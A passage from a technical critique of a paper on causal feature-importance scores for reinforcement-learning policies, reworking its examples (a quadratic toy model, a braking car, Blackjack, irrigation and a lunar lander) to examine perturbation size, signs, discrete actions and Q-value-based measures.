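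With these rounded inputs, the action should be 0.50 − 2·0.86² + 3·(−0.88) − 0.23 = −3.85. The paper prints 3.83, apparently missing the minus sign from −3.83. This doesn't change the importance vector, because the action's noise cancels, but recovering that noise from the printed action gives 7.45 instead of −0.23.

Now take S₁ and a δ of 0.1 (the paper gives the general expressions, and the arithmetic here fills in the numbers):

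1. The noise in S₂ is 0.86 − 2·0.50 = −0.14.
2. S₁ goes from 0.50 to 0.60.
3. S₂ becomes 2·0.60 − 0.14 = 1.06. S₃ does not depend on S₁, so it stays at −0.88.
4. The term c₁S₁ adds 0.100 to the action. The squared term goes from −1.479 to −2.247, which subtracts 0.768. The action falls by 0.668.
5. Dividing 0.668 by 0.1 gives an importance of 6.68.

Saliency leaves S₂ at 0.86, so the action rises by 0.1 and the score is 1.

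For any δ, the signed change in the action divided by δ is

c₁ + c₂c₁₂(c₁₂(2s₁ + δ) + 2u₂) = 1 − 4(1.72 + 2δ) = −5.88 − 8δ

The same calculation for the other variables gives these results, with importance and saliency averaged over a small δ and −δ:

| Variable | Signed total effect | Importance | Saliency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S₁ | −5.88 − 8δ | 5.88 | 1 |
| S₂ | −3.44 − 2δ | 3.44 | 3.44 |
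| S₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| V | −3 | 3 | not defined |

Of the three features, S₁ has the lowest saliency but the highest importance. The policy doesn't receive V as an input, so V has no saliency, but it still has an importance, as precipitation does in the irrigation problem.

### What the recovered noise contributes

The importance of S₁ depends on the recovered noise u₂. A plain intervention would average over U₂ instead, giving a signed effect of −7 − 8δ. But the recorded value of S₂ already contains the information in u₂, since s₂ = c₁₂s₁ + u₂, so the signed effect given u₂ can also be written without a noise term, as c₁ + c₂c₁₂(2s₂ + c₁₂δ).

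Leaving out the noise by mistake has a much larger effect. Suppose a program predicts the new S₂ from S₁ alone, gets 1.20 instead of 1.06, and compares the resulting action with a recorded action that includes the noise. The score for S₁ is then 13 with a δ of 0.1 and 59 with a δ of 0.01. For a smooth policy, a score that grows sharply as δ shrinks is a good sign of this bug.

### What averaging over both directions does

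With a δ of −0.1, S₁ falls to 0.40, S₂ falls to 0.66 and the action rises by 0.508, for a score of 5.08. Averaging 6.68 and 5.08 cancels the δ term and gives 5.88.

It disappears because the policy is quadratic in S₁ and both perturbations are small enough that the signed effect stays negative. Once |δ| exceeds 0.735, the effect changes sign for one direction of perturbation and the terms no longer cancel. With a δ of 1, the two scores are 13.88 and 2.12, which average 8.

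Wang and colleagues say that taking the maximum of the two scores is also viable. In this example the maximum is 5.88 + 8|δ|, so the score depends on δ again. In their sensitivity analysis, the importance of S₁ is linear in δ while its saliency is constant. That result matches perturbing in one direction or taking the maximum, but not the average they say they used in their simulations, which would be constant for small δ.

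### Signs and cancellation

For a small δ, raising S₁ by one unit adds 1 to the action directly and subtracts 6.88 through S₂, for a net change of −5.88. The importance is the absolute value of this change, 5.88, so it doesn't show that the net effect is negative or that the two paths oppose each other.

Changing c₁ shows how misleading this can get (these variations are not in the paper):

| c₁ | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect | Saliency | Importance |
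| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1 | −6.88 | −5.88 | 1 | 5.88 |
| 3.44 | +3.44 | −6.88 | −3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| 6.88 | +6.88 | −6.88 | 0 | 6.88 | 0 |

In the middle row, importance and saliency are equal even though the total and direct effects have opposite signs. In the last row, the importance of S₁ is nearly zero, at 8δ, or 0.08 when δ is 0.01. S₁ therefore has the lowest importance of the three features but the highest saliency.

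The near-zero score correctly measures how the action would have changed if S₁ had really been a little higher, but it does not mean that the policy ignores S₁. If a faulty sensor raised the reading of S₁ by 0.1 without any real change in S₁, S₂ would not respond and the action would rise by 0.688. Whether an importance score should include effects through other features is a separate question.

The simplest remedy is to report the direct and total effects side by side, with their signs. Both can be computed from the runs already needed for the comparison with saliency.

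Zhang and colleagues keep the signs of effects in their causal graphs. In one state of the strategy game MicroRTS, they find that ranged and heavy units on the same side reduce each other's numbers, with effects of −0.88 and −0.55. They interpret this as a trade-off in what the agent produces. Without the minus signs, this relationship would look the same as one between two kinds of unit that support each other.

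They standardize numerical features and by default compare a value of 1 (one standard deviation above the average) with a value of 0 (the average), which also avoids having to choose a small δ. The comparison is the same in every state, but a feature's current value may be far from both values.

Absolute values are useful when averaging effects over many states. If a feature raises the action by 2 in half the states and lowers it by 2 in the rest, the signed effects average to 0 and the absolute effects to 2. In ExplainableSCM, da Costa Cunha and colleagues average the absolute gradients in this way. A single decision has only the two directions of δ to average over, so the sign is worth keeping.

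*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting scores of this general kind. Two of the items are whether the scores are signed, absolute or normalized, and how the inputs were perturbed.

### Choosing the perturbation size

Wang and colleagues recommend making δ as small as is computationally feasible. This works for a smooth policy, where a small δ gives approximately the slope at the current state. The accuracy of the fitted equations limits how small δ can usefully be, because the same error in the predicted change has ten times the effect when δ is a tenth as large.

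The recommendation fails for a policy that switches between fixed actions. The braking car is an example. It accelerates as hard as it can until the distance left falls to a fixed threshold, and then it brakes as hard as it can. (The printed equation has the two actions the wrong way round, but the description beside it is clear.) Suppose the threshold is 50 meters and the acceleration is 1 or −1, both invented. Averaged over both directions, the importance of the distance left is:

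| Distance left | δ = 0.5 m | δ = 1 m | δ = 5 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50.6 m | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 54 m | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 60 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 50.6 meters, a δ of 0.5 doesn't reach the threshold, so the score is zero. A δ of 1 reaches it in one direction and changes the action by 2, so the scores for the two directions are 2 and 0, and their average is 1. A δ of 5 changes the action by the same amount, but the score is smaller because the change is divided by δ. It also gives a non-zero score at 54 meters, which is 4 meters from the threshold.

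The zeros in this table are misleading, because the policy uses only the distance left. The car's current speed also has an importance of zero at every step, but that zero is correct, because the threshold depends on the car's top speed and not on its current speed. The two cases look the same in the importance vector. Sarpong and Commey describe the same problem for gradients, which are close to zero wherever a function is locally flat, even if the feature matters a great deal.

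No δ is correct for such a policy. A small δ identifies only the features that are close to changing the action, and a large one includes action switches that are far from the current state. Reporting the smallest change that flips the action would probably be more useful. At 54 meters, that change is a reduction of 4 meters.

A large δ can also produce a state unlike any in the trajectories, so the fitted equations and the policy have to extrapolate. The causal model prevents only some of these states, because it updates a feature's effects but not its causes. If you raise the car's distance left, the distance covered doesn't change, and the two no longer add up to the length of the track. This mismatch doesn't matter for the car, whose policy ignores the distance covered, but it could matter for a policy that uses both.

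### Units and discrete features

Dividing by δ makes the score depend on the feature's units. If S₁ in the worked example were measured in units a tenth as large, its value would be 5.0 instead of 0.50, and its importance would fall from 5.88 to 0.588. That would move it from first place to last without any change in the policy. Features therefore need a common scale before they are ranked, which is a good reason to express δ as a fraction of each feature's range.

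Averaging the effects of changes in opposite directions isn't possible for every feature. In Blackjack, Wang and colleagues change the player's hand total and the dealer's card by 1, the smallest step available. The third feature records whether the player has an ace that can count as 11. They flip this feature, and a flip has no opposite direction to average over.

Flipping the ace feature is also a much bigger change than moving the hand total by 1. The flip covers the feature's whole range, while a step of 1 is about 5% of a range of 21. If the ace gets a higher score than the hand total, part of the difference may come from the size of the perturbation.

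### Why scores with different δ are not comparable

Wang and colleagues warn against comparing importance vectors that use different perturbation sizes. The worked example shows why. These scores are all for the same state and the same policy, with a perturbation in one direction only:

| δ | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 9.88 | 4.44 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 6.68 | 3.64 | 3 |
| −0.1 | 5.08 | 3.24 | 3 |
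| −0.5 | 1.88 | 2.44 | 3 |

The ranking reverses between the first row and the last. Averaging over both directions gives 5.88, 3.44 and 3. These averages are the same for either perturbation size only because this policy is quadratic.

To bring results with different δ closer together, Wang and colleagues suggest dividing every importance score by the highest one across all features and time steps. This makes the highest score 1 but doesn't make the rest match. For this single state, the first row becomes 1, 0.45 and 0.30, and the second becomes 1, 0.54 and 0.45. Dividing also removes the units, so you can no longer tell how much the action would change.

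### The sensitivity analysis

Wang and colleagues repeated their calculations with several perturbation sizes δ in the car, lunar lander and Blackjack problems. For the car, a larger δ gave non-zero importance at more time steps and a lower peak, as in the table of distances. Normalizing made all the peaks equal to 1 but did not change the widths of the curves, because it only rescales their height.

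When the perturbation size changed, the lander's curves kept the same general trend, though their values and exact shape varied slightly. In Blackjack the scores changed more, since even the smallest step is a sizable part of the range, but the curves kept a similar overall shape. The comparison excluded the lander's leg contacts and Blackjack's ace feature, which are binary and have no perturbation size to vary.

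They conclude that the method is robust in both problems. The evidence is fairly thin because it comes from how the curves look. They don't report how often the top-ranked feature changes with δ, which someone using the explanation would need to know.

It is also unclear which δ produced the main results. In the description of the experiments, Wang and colleagues give 0.1 of each feature's range for irrigation and 0.1 "after normalization" for the car. In the sensitivity analysis, however, they say their experiments used 0.01 of the range for continuous features.

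The discrepancy probably matters little for irrigation because the policy is smooth. With the published policy and the state where radiation is 0.70, the direct effect of radiation averages 2.11 for either value of δ. The discrepancy matters a lot for the car because a δ ten times as large makes the peak about ten times as wide and a tenth as high.

The car's results allow a rough estimate, not given in the paper, of δ as a fraction of the track length. The importance is non-zero from step 303 to step 322, so the car starts braking at around step 312. If it reaches top speed before then and stops exactly at the end, the track length equals the distance it would cover in 312 steps at top speed. The 20 steps with non-zero importance therefore cover about 6% of the track. This stretch includes the effects of perturbations in both directions, so δ is about half of it, or 3% of the track.

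A δ of 0.1 of the range would have produced a stretch of roughly 60 steps, and a δ of 0.01 a stretch of about 6. But if "normalization" means dividing by the standard deviation, which is roughly 0.3 of the track's length, then a δ of 0.1 after normalization is about 3% of the track, between those two values. This is the most likely setting for the car.

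## Handling discrete actions and earlier moves: Blackjack

In Blackjack, as with the braking car, a crucial feature can have an action-based importance of zero. The player either draws another card or sticks. Suppose a policy draws on any total below 17. Changing the total by 1 then changes the action only at 16 and 17, so only there does the total get a non-zero score. At 13 it scores zero, the same as a feature the policy ignores.

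### Why action labels cannot be subtracted

The formula for action-based importance subtracts one action from another, which makes sense for amounts of water but not for a choice between engines. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a documentation page from a standard library of test environments, numbers the lander's four actions 0 (do nothing), 1 (left engine), 2 (main engine) and 3 (right engine). Switching from the left engine to the main engine therefore counts as a change of 1, while switching from doing nothing to the right engine counts as a change of 3. Numbering the engines differently would change both values even if the policy stayed the same.

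Averaging labels is no better, because the average of the left engine (1) and the right engine (3) is 2, the main engine. Averaging over possible noise values, as Wang and colleagues suggest for non-additive noise, could therefore give an engine the policy would never have fired. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, also point out that summing discrete actions isn't meaningful.

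With two actions labeled 0 and 1, as in Blackjack, any switch between them changes the label by 1, and the average label is the probability of action 1, so the problem arises only with three or more actions.

The simplest alternative is to record 1 if the action changed and 0 if it didn't. If the policy gives each action a probability, you can measure how far the probabilities moved:

d = ½ Σₐ |p′(a) − p(a)|

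Here p(a) is the probability of action a in the original state and p′(a) is its probability after the perturbation. In an invented example, the lander's action probabilities go from (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1). The distance d is then 0.1, even though the main engine is still the most likely choice. For a deterministic policy, d is 1 if the action changes and 0 otherwise.

Other recent work also treats discrete and continuous actions differently. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek explain the probability of each action when actions are discrete and the expected action when they are continuous. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which traces actions back to patterns in the training data, compares probability distributions for discrete actions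 and uses squared error for continuous ones.

If a policy always picks the action with the highest Q-value, its action probabilities don't help because they are all 0 or 1, but its Q-values still change gradually.

### Importance measured in Q-values

Wang and colleagues define Q-value-based importance as

Qwᵢ = |Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)| / δ

where s and a are the recorded state and action, s′ is the state after feature i has changed and its descendants have responded, and a′ is the counterfactual action in s′. As before, they average the scores for the two directions. If drawing is worth −0.30 on a total of 13 and −0.34 on a total of 14 (invented values), the score for the upward step is 0.04, although the policy draws in both cases.

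The weakness of this measure is that a feature can change the value of a situation without affecting the decision. The paper's example is crop pests, which reduce the harvest but don't change how much water the crop should get.

They also construct a one-step problem where the measure ranks the features wrongly. The state has two features, S₁ and S₂, which both lie between −1 and 1, as does the action a. The reward is

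R = 100·S₂ + a·S₁

The agent can't influence the first term, so the best policy ignores S₂ and chooses a = −1 if S₁ is negative and a = 1 otherwise. With only one step, the Q-value equals the reward. Changing S₂ therefore affects the Q-value much more than changing S₁ does, and the Q-value-based measure ranks S₂ first.

Wang and colleagues report that the action-based measure correctly ranks S₁ first, but it does so only near the boundary. The table gives scores for two states with δ = 0.1, averaged over both directions. The paper does not include these calculations or the last measure, which uses the gap between the Q-values of a = 1 and a = −1.

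| Measure | S₁ when S₁ = 0.5 | S₁ when S₁ = 0.05 | S₂ in either state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action-based | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Q-value-based | 1 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Change in the Q-value gap | 2 | 2 | 0 |

At S₁ = 0.5, the action-based measure is zero for both features. It identifies S₁ only when S₁ is within 0.1 of the boundary, a tenth of its range.

The Q-value-based score of S₁ drops by half near the boundary, where S₁ determines the action. Lowering S₁ from 0.05 to −0.05 flips the action from 1 to −1, but the reward from the second term is 0.05 in both cases, so the flip adds nothing to the score. This happens because two actions have about the same value where a good policy switches between them.

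The gap works in both states. It equals 2·S₁, since the S₂ term is the same for both actions and cancels. Crop pests would cancel too if they reduced the harvest equally at every level of watering. With more than two actions, you could use the gap between the chosen action and the best alternative. This requires accurate Q-values for actions the policy rarely takes, and those estimates tend to be the least accurate.

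Wang and colleagues recommend action-based importance by default, with Q-value-based importance as a supplement. This is good advice for continuous actions. For discrete actions, action-based importance is often zero, and Q-value-based importance doesn't distinguish a decisive feature from one like the pests. Reporting the gap as well would distinguish them.

### Evidence from chess and a gridworld

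Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) found the same weakness in chess in *Explain Your Move*. They explained a move by removing one piece at a time and measuring how the Q-values changed. In one position, removing White's queen made every move much worse, so earlier methods marked the queen as important even though it had no part in the tactic.

Their remedy is to turn the Q-values into shares with a softmax:

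P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(b))

If two moves have Q-values of 2 and 1, the better one has a share of 0.73. If removing the queen lowers both values by 5, the share is still 0.73, so the queen gets no credit. The score starts from Δp, the drop in the chosen move's share. Puri and colleagues combine it with K = 1/(1 + D), where D measures how much the relative shares of the other moves changed:

score = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

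With a Δp of 0.3, the score is 0.46 if the other moves keep their relative shares (D = 0) and 0.27 if D is 3. Pieces that mainly affect other moves therefore get less credit. The softmax depends on the scale of the rewards, which is a drawback. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would raise the share of 0.73 to 0.99995, and most small changes would then disappear.

In a test of the maps, 40 chess players worked on 15 puzzles. They solved 57% without a map, 72% with the new maps, and only 25% with maps based on the raw change in the chosen move's Q-value, a 2018 method by Iyer and colleagues. The paper's text describes the raw maps as marginally better than none, which contradicts these figures. The raw score is close to Q-value-based importance, except that it keeps the original action, so the result is a warning against showing Q-value changes on their own.

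A gridworld from Beechey and colleagues isolates the problem further. An agent moves north from each of four squares, and the Q-value of that move is 8 in the lower two and 9 in the upper two. They used Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over the different orders in which features can become known. On a lower square, the vertical coordinate gets −0.5, because knowing it reduces the expected value from 8.5 to 8. Yet the agent would go north even without knowing the coordinate. Their 2025 paper separates explanations of behavior, outcomes and predictions, and under that division the −0.5 explains a prediction of reward. Q-value-based importance also mostly explains predicted reward, although it allows the action to change when the feature does.

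### The Blackjack experiment

In their Blackjack experiment, Wang and colleagues describe the state by the player's total, whether the player has a usable ace, and the dealer's visible card. An ace is usable if it can count as 11 without pushing the total over 21. A hand with a usable ace is called soft, and any other hand is hard. According to the rules in Gymnasium's *Blackjack*, the cards come from an infinite deck, so earlier cards don't affect the odds. A player who goes over 21 loses immediately. If the player sticks, the dealer draws until reaching at least 17, and the total closer to 21 wins.

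The agent learned by on-policy Monte Carlo control. It played complete games, averaged the results that followed each action in each state, and shifted towards the actions with better averages. The causal model includes the previous total, ace, dealer's card and action as well as the current ones. Wang and colleagues interpreted the noise in the player's total as the value of the card the player received. They changed the total and the dealer's card by 1 and flipped the ace variable.

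Some of these perturbations produce impossible states. Adding 1 to a total of 21 gives 22, which ends the game. Flipping the ace on a total of 8 gives a soft 8, but the lowest soft hand is 12, from two aces. The policy never had to decide in such states, so its Q-values there mean little.

For one recorded game, the Q-value-based scores showed four patterns:

- All features had their highest importance at the first step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the state being closest to the policy's decision boundary.
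- The dealer's current and previous card had the same importance throughout, because it is the same card.
- The current and previous total had nearly the same importance. They occasionally differed because changing the previous total also changed the previous action.
- The ace was most important at steps 2 and 5, where flipping it would have changed the best action.

The first and last patterns contradict each other unless "all features" leaves out the ace. The explanation for the first is also doubtful because, as the example with S₁ and S₂ showed, being near a boundary doesn't by itself make the value of the chosen action change more. More likely, an extra point greatly changed the chance of winning from that hand.

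The equal scores for the dealer's two cards describe one influence twice. Adding them up would count the card double.

The action-based measure gave the player's total zero importance at most steps, because changing the total by one point didn't change the action. Wang and colleagues conclude that the Q-value-based measure gives the more reasonable explanation, because the total is crucial to the decision. Their argument relies on already knowing that the total matters, so it offers no way to tell, in a less familiar problem, whether a high score belongs to a feature like the total or to one like the pests.

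### Carrying an early change forward

Temporal importance is the importance of past states and actions. To compute it, Wang and colleagues chain copies of the one-step model, so that the state and action in one copy feed into the state in the next. They assume that the causal relations don't change over time, so every copy uses the same fitted equations, though each step has its own noise.

To measure how much a feature at step 1 affected the action at step 3, you recover the noise at all three steps and change the feature by δ. You then recompute the rest of that state, the action, the next state and so on, up to the action at step 3. The change in the step-3 action, divided by δ, is the temporal importance. For a past action, you change that action and recompute the later steps in the same way. The Q-value-based version compares Q-values at the last step instead of actions.

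The effect of changing a state can fade over later actions. In an invented example, a controller's state X is the distance from a target, its action is A = −0.5X, and the next state is X + A plus noise. Raising X by 1 at the first step changes the first action by −0.5, so the second state is only 0.5 higher. The second action then changes by −0.25, the third state is 0.25 higher, and the third action changes by −0.125.

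| Change made at | Importance of the state for the third action | Importance of the action for the third action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Step 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Step 3 | 0.5 | not applicable |

The early change fades because the policy corrects for it. If you held the first two actions at their recorded values, raising X at the first step would change the third action by 0.5, as much as raising X at the third step would.

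Temporal importance explains a decision by what came before it. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) adds explanations based on what happens later. In its example, based on a Mario game, running into an enemy helps the agent defeat it at a later time step. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the predicted reward by how far ahead it lies. In a brick-breaking game, the bricks mattered relatively more for the reward expected 40 steps ahead than for the next step's reward. A single Q-value adds these rewards together, so importance based on it can't show this difference.

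### The five-step game

Wang and colleagues chained the Blackjack model over five steps and computed the Q-value-based importance of everything before the last action. The importance of the player's total and the dealer's card stayed flat over time, while the importance of past actions rose towards the last step.

The flat curves are expected because the dealer's card stays the same throughout the game, and an extra point in the player's total usually remains as more cards arrive. Unlike the controller, the policy can't correct the total, because it can't give cards back.

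The rising curve for past actions is harder to accept. Wang and colleagues say it rises because older actions should generally have less impact. But sticking ends the game for the player, so if any earlier hit had been a stick, there would have been no last decision to explain. The chained model still computes the later steps as if the game had continued.

Even if sticking only meant skipping a card, there would be no obvious reason for the effect to fade. Skipping a 5 would lower every later total by 5 points, whether the player did so at the first step or the third. The rise may therefore come from the fitted equations or the particular cards in this game.

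They also leave out the importance of the last action for itself, reasoning that it is always one. That is true for the action-based measure, but with Q-values the importance would be the difference between the values of drawing and sticking in that state.

A five-step game is also unusual. The training games averaged only about 1.5 samples each, so the equations were learned mostly from much shorter games, and any errors in them can accumulate over the five copies.

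### When a card is not additive noise

An additive model can't represent a drawn card correctly, even though the card is the natural interpretation of the noise. The following calculations, which are not in the paper, use Gymnasium's rules and assume that the model has learned the average next total perfectly.

Suppose the player has a soft 16, an ace and a 5, and draws another 5. The total is now 21. Had it been a soft 17, the same card would have brought it to 22. The ace would then have had to count as 1, leaving a hard 12. The table shows what each card does to the two hands:

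| Card | From soft 16 | From soft 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ace | soft 17 | soft 18 |
| 2 | soft 18 | soft 19 |
| 3 | soft 19 | soft 20 |
| 4 | soft 20 | soft 21 |
| 5 | soft 21 | hard 12 |
| 6 | hard 12 | hard 13 |
| 7 | hard 13 | hard 14 |
| 8 | hard 14 | hard 15 |
| 9 | hard 15 | hard 16 |
| 10, jack, queen or king | hard 16 | hard 17 |
| Average total | 213/13 ≈ 16.38 | 216/13 ≈ 16.62 |

The last row of cards counts four times in the average, because four of the 13 ranks are worth 10.

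The additive model makes its prediction in three steps:

1. It predicts 16.38 from the soft 16. The actual total was 21, so the noise is 21 − 16.38 = 4.62.
2. It changes the previous hand to a soft 17, for which the average next total is 16.62.
3. It adds the noise back and gets 16.62 + 4.62, or about 21.2.

The correct answer is 12. The additive model raises the next total by 3/13, about 0.23, whatever the card was. The total actually rises by 1 for twelve of the 13 ranks and falls by 9 for the 5. The model predicts the average of these changes, which isn't right for any card. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the model already predicts that average perfectly.

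The ace has the same problem. A soft 16 stays soft after drawing any of five of the 13 ranks, and a soft 17 after any of four. The recorded hand stayed soft, so the noise is 1 − 5/13 = 8/13. The model's counterfactual value for the ace is therefore 4/13 + 8/13 = 12/13. The true value is 0, because the ace no longer counts as 11 in the counterfactual hand.

The predicted next state is therefore a total of 21.2 with a usable-ace value of 0.92, which rounds to a soft 21. Any sensible policy sticks on that hand. If the player had still drawn on the soft 17, the real hand would have been a hard 12, and a good policy would have drawn again against the dealer's 10. So the model predicts no change in the action when the action would have flipped.

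The upward step should score 1 for the importance of the previous total. The downward step should score 0, because a soft 15 plus a 5 makes a soft 20, and the policy also sticks on that. The correct average is therefore 0.5, but the model gives 0. The Q-value-based score is also wrong, because the model compares one soft 21 with another and so leaves out the drop in value from a hand that can't lose to one that probably will.

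The additive model also makes an error when the previous action is changed. Suppose the player has a hard 10 and draws a 5, for a total of 15. The average total after drawing on a hard 10 is 17.31, so the recovered noise is −2.31. If the player had stuck, the total would have stayed at 10, but the model returns 10 − 2.31 = 7.69. It removes the average effect of drawing a card but keeps the noise from a card that the player would not have drawn. This error affects the importance of past actions throughout the chain.

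### Recovering the card or bounding the answer

None of this is necessary in Blackjack, because you can always work out the value of a drawn card from the hand totals before and after it and whether each hand has a usable ace. You can recover the 5, change the previous hand to a soft 17 and apply the rules to get a hard 12. Where the rules are known, it makes sense to write them into the causal model and fit only the unknown equations.

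A general model for discrete states, such as the commonly used Gumbel-max model, doesn't automatically solve the problem. As *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) describes it, the Gumbel-max model scores each possible next state by adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of that state's probability, and the state with the highest score occurs. The random numbers are the noise, and the counterfactual uses only values consistent with what happened.

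This never produces an impossible total such as 21.2. For the soft 17, though, it gives a soft 21 with probability 13/17 (about 76%) and a hard 17 with probability 4/17 (about 24%), but never the correct hard 12. These probabilities are again not from a published calculation.

The hard 12 is impossible in this model because of counterfactual stability. Under this property, as defined in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025), the observed outcome can change to another only if the other's probability is multiplied by a larger factor. Going from a soft 16 to a soft 17, the chances of a soft 21 and a hard 12 both stay at 1/13, so the soft 21 can't become a hard 12. A 5 turns a soft 16 into a soft 21 and a soft 17 into a hard 12, but this can't be seen from the probabilities.

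Many causal models can fit the same transition probabilities, so Lally and colleagues compute bounds on the counterfactual that hold across all of them. In Blackjack, the transition probabilities alone give bounds of 0 to 1 for the hard 12, which rule nothing out.

To narrow such bounds, they assume counterfactual stability and monotonicity, which includes the rule that a possible outcome that didn't occur can't become more likely in the counterfactual. Monotonicity alone would cap the probability of the hard 12 at 1/13, and adding stability lowers the cap to 0, so the narrower bounds exclude the true value. Both assumptions may be reasonable elsewhere, but a card that turns 21 into 12 violates them. Dropping them is a problem in a chained model, because loose bounds quickly compound over several steps, as Lally and colleagues note.

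## Reading importance vectors in control tasks: irrigation and lunar landing

Irrigation avoids most of the difficulties with Blackjack because the action is an amount of water and the policy responds smoothly to its inputs. Wang and colleagues also give the equations of the simulator and the policy, so anyone can calculate the importance vector by hand and compare it with their results. The irrigation calculations below are not in the paper.

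### From a score to a claim that could be wrong

A score such as "radiation: 2.11" predicts nothing until you know four things: the state, the perturbation size δ, the measure (action or Q-value) and the paths (whether the other features may respond). With those details, it becomes a claim like this:

In the state with humidity 0.12, crop weight 0.44 and radiation 0.70, raising radiation by 0.1 with humidity and crop weight fixed increases the water from 0.67 to 0.89.

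Anyone who can run the policy can check this claim, which is wrong if the water stays at 0.67. The statement "Radiation is the main driver of the policy" is much harder to refute because it doesn't specify a state or a change.

Averaging over both directions makes the prediction slightly less precise. A score of 2.11 implies a change of 0.21 for a δ of 0.1, but the water rises by 0.23 when radiation goes up and falls by 0.20 when radiation goes down.

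### The direct effects in the irrigation problem

With H for humidity, C for crop weight and D for radiation, the policy releases this much water:

I = (D² − 0.4H) · (1.6C + 0.2) / 0.6

In the simulator, the crop grows fastest when 0.4H + 0.6I equals D², so the ideal amount of water is (D² − 0.4H)/0.6. The policy multiplies this amount by 1.6C + 0.2, which gives too little water to crops with a weight C below 0.5 and too much to crops above it.

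For the state that Wang and colleagues explain, the formula gives

(0.49 − 0.048) · (0.704 + 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.442 · 0.904 / 0.6 = 0.666

which matches the 0.67 in the paper. The ideal amount would have been 0.74.

The direct effects are the slopes of this formula:

- Humidity: −0.4 · 0.904 / 0.6 = −0.60
- Crop weight: 0.442 · 1.6 / 0.6 = 1.18
- Radiation: 2 · 0.70 · 0.904 / 0.6 = 2.11

Humidity therefore has the smallest direct effect of the three, although it has the largest entry in [0.8, 0.1, 0.1], the illustrative vector Wang and colleagues use to introduce the format.

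### The path through crop weight

Humidity and radiation can also affect the water through crop weight. The simulator's growth equation can be written as

C = C′ + 0.07 · (1 − G²) + 0.03ε, where G = 0.4H + 0.6I′ − D²

Here C′ is yesterday's crop weight, ε is the random part of the growth, and G measures how far the crop is from ideal conditions. The paper doesn't specify which day the water I′ is from. If today's humidity affects today's crop weight, I′ must be yesterday's water, because otherwise the crop weight and the water would each depend on the other.

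Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Causal Path-Specific Importance in Structural Causal Model*, give a convenient way to compute the effect along this path. They prove that, for smooth equations with independent noise terms, a path's effect is the product of the slopes of its arrows, and that the effects of all paths add up to the total effect. They also keep the sign of each score.

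The slope of crop weight is −0.056G with respect to humidity and 0.196G with respect to radiation. Multiplying both by 1.18, the slope of water with respect to crop weight, gives −0.066G for humidity and 0.231G for radiation. If G is between −1 and 1, the path through crop weight contributes at most about 0.07 for humidity and 0.23 for radiation, roughly a tenth of the direct effects.

In this state the limits are tighter. G equals 0.6I′ − 0.442, so if yesterday's water was between 0 and 1, G is between −0.44 and 0.16. The total effects are then:

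| Variable | Direct effect | Total effect if yesterday's water was 0 | Total effect if yesterday's water was 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humidity | −0.60 | −0.57 | −0.61 |
| Crop weight | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Radiation | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.15 |
| Precipitation | none | −0.40 | −0.43 |

The path is weak because a crop gains at most 0.1 in weight per day, so today's humidity can hardly change today's crop weight.

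### Comparison with the published result

Wang and colleagues report that humidity's importance is higher than its saliency, because changing the humidity also changes the crop weight and so changes the action "more drastically". They say the same applies to radiation.

Their equations don't support this. If yesterday's water was below 0.74, extra humidity today makes the crop grow faster, and the policy gives a heavier crop more water. This partly offsets the direct effect of humidity, which is to reduce the water, so the importance of humidity is lower than its saliency. The importance is higher than the saliency only if yesterday's water was above 0.74, and by less than 2% if the water can't exceed 1.

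You can also estimate how likely that is. Humidity is 0.3 times yesterday's humidity plus 0.7 times today's precipitation. With today's precipitation at 0.07, yesterday's humidity must have been about 0.24. Assuming typical growth since then, the policy would have released more than 0.74 only if yesterday's radiation was above about 0.82. Radiation is uniform between 0 and 1, so the chance is about 18%.

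The timing is also a problem, because the policy's amount of water is ideal only if today's water enters the growth equation together with today's humidity and radiation. In that case the crop grows after the policy has watered it, so the crop weight the policy receives can't depend on today's humidity. The path through crop weight then disappears, and importance equals saliency for all three features. Under either timing, a large gap between the two measures would have to come from errors in the fitted networks.

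The result for precipitation is much better supported. Precipitation has no saliency, but an extra unit of it raises humidity by 0.7, so its importance through humidity is 0.7 · 0.60 = 0.42. If there is 0.1 more rain today, the policy supplies about 0.04 less water. Yesterday's humidity has an importance of about 0.3 · 0.60 = 0.18 through today's humidity. Calculating either number requires an equation for how humidity changes, which saliency doesn't have.

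### Three phases of a lunar landing

The lunar lander is a harder case because its policy is a neural network, with no formula to check against. The state has eight features: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical speed, angle, angular velocity, and whether each of the two legs touches the ground. Wang and colleagues trained the policy as a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the Q-value of each action so that the agent can pick the action with the highest Q-value.

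Wang and colleagues computed the importance of the features at every step of one landing. They found three peaks, which they interpret as three phases, and they show one importance vector from each phase:

| Phase | Steps | Step shown | Features that stand out | Their explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free fall | 0–70 | 48 | Angle, angular velocity, horizontal speed | The lander has to rotate to cancel its initial sideways motion |
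| Adjusting | 70–170 | 129 | Vertical speed, which gains importance | A high vertical speed is more dangerous near the ground |
| Touchdown | 170 to the end | 216 | Horizontal position and speed | A change could make the lander miss the landing zone, and correcting it takes more effort on the ground |

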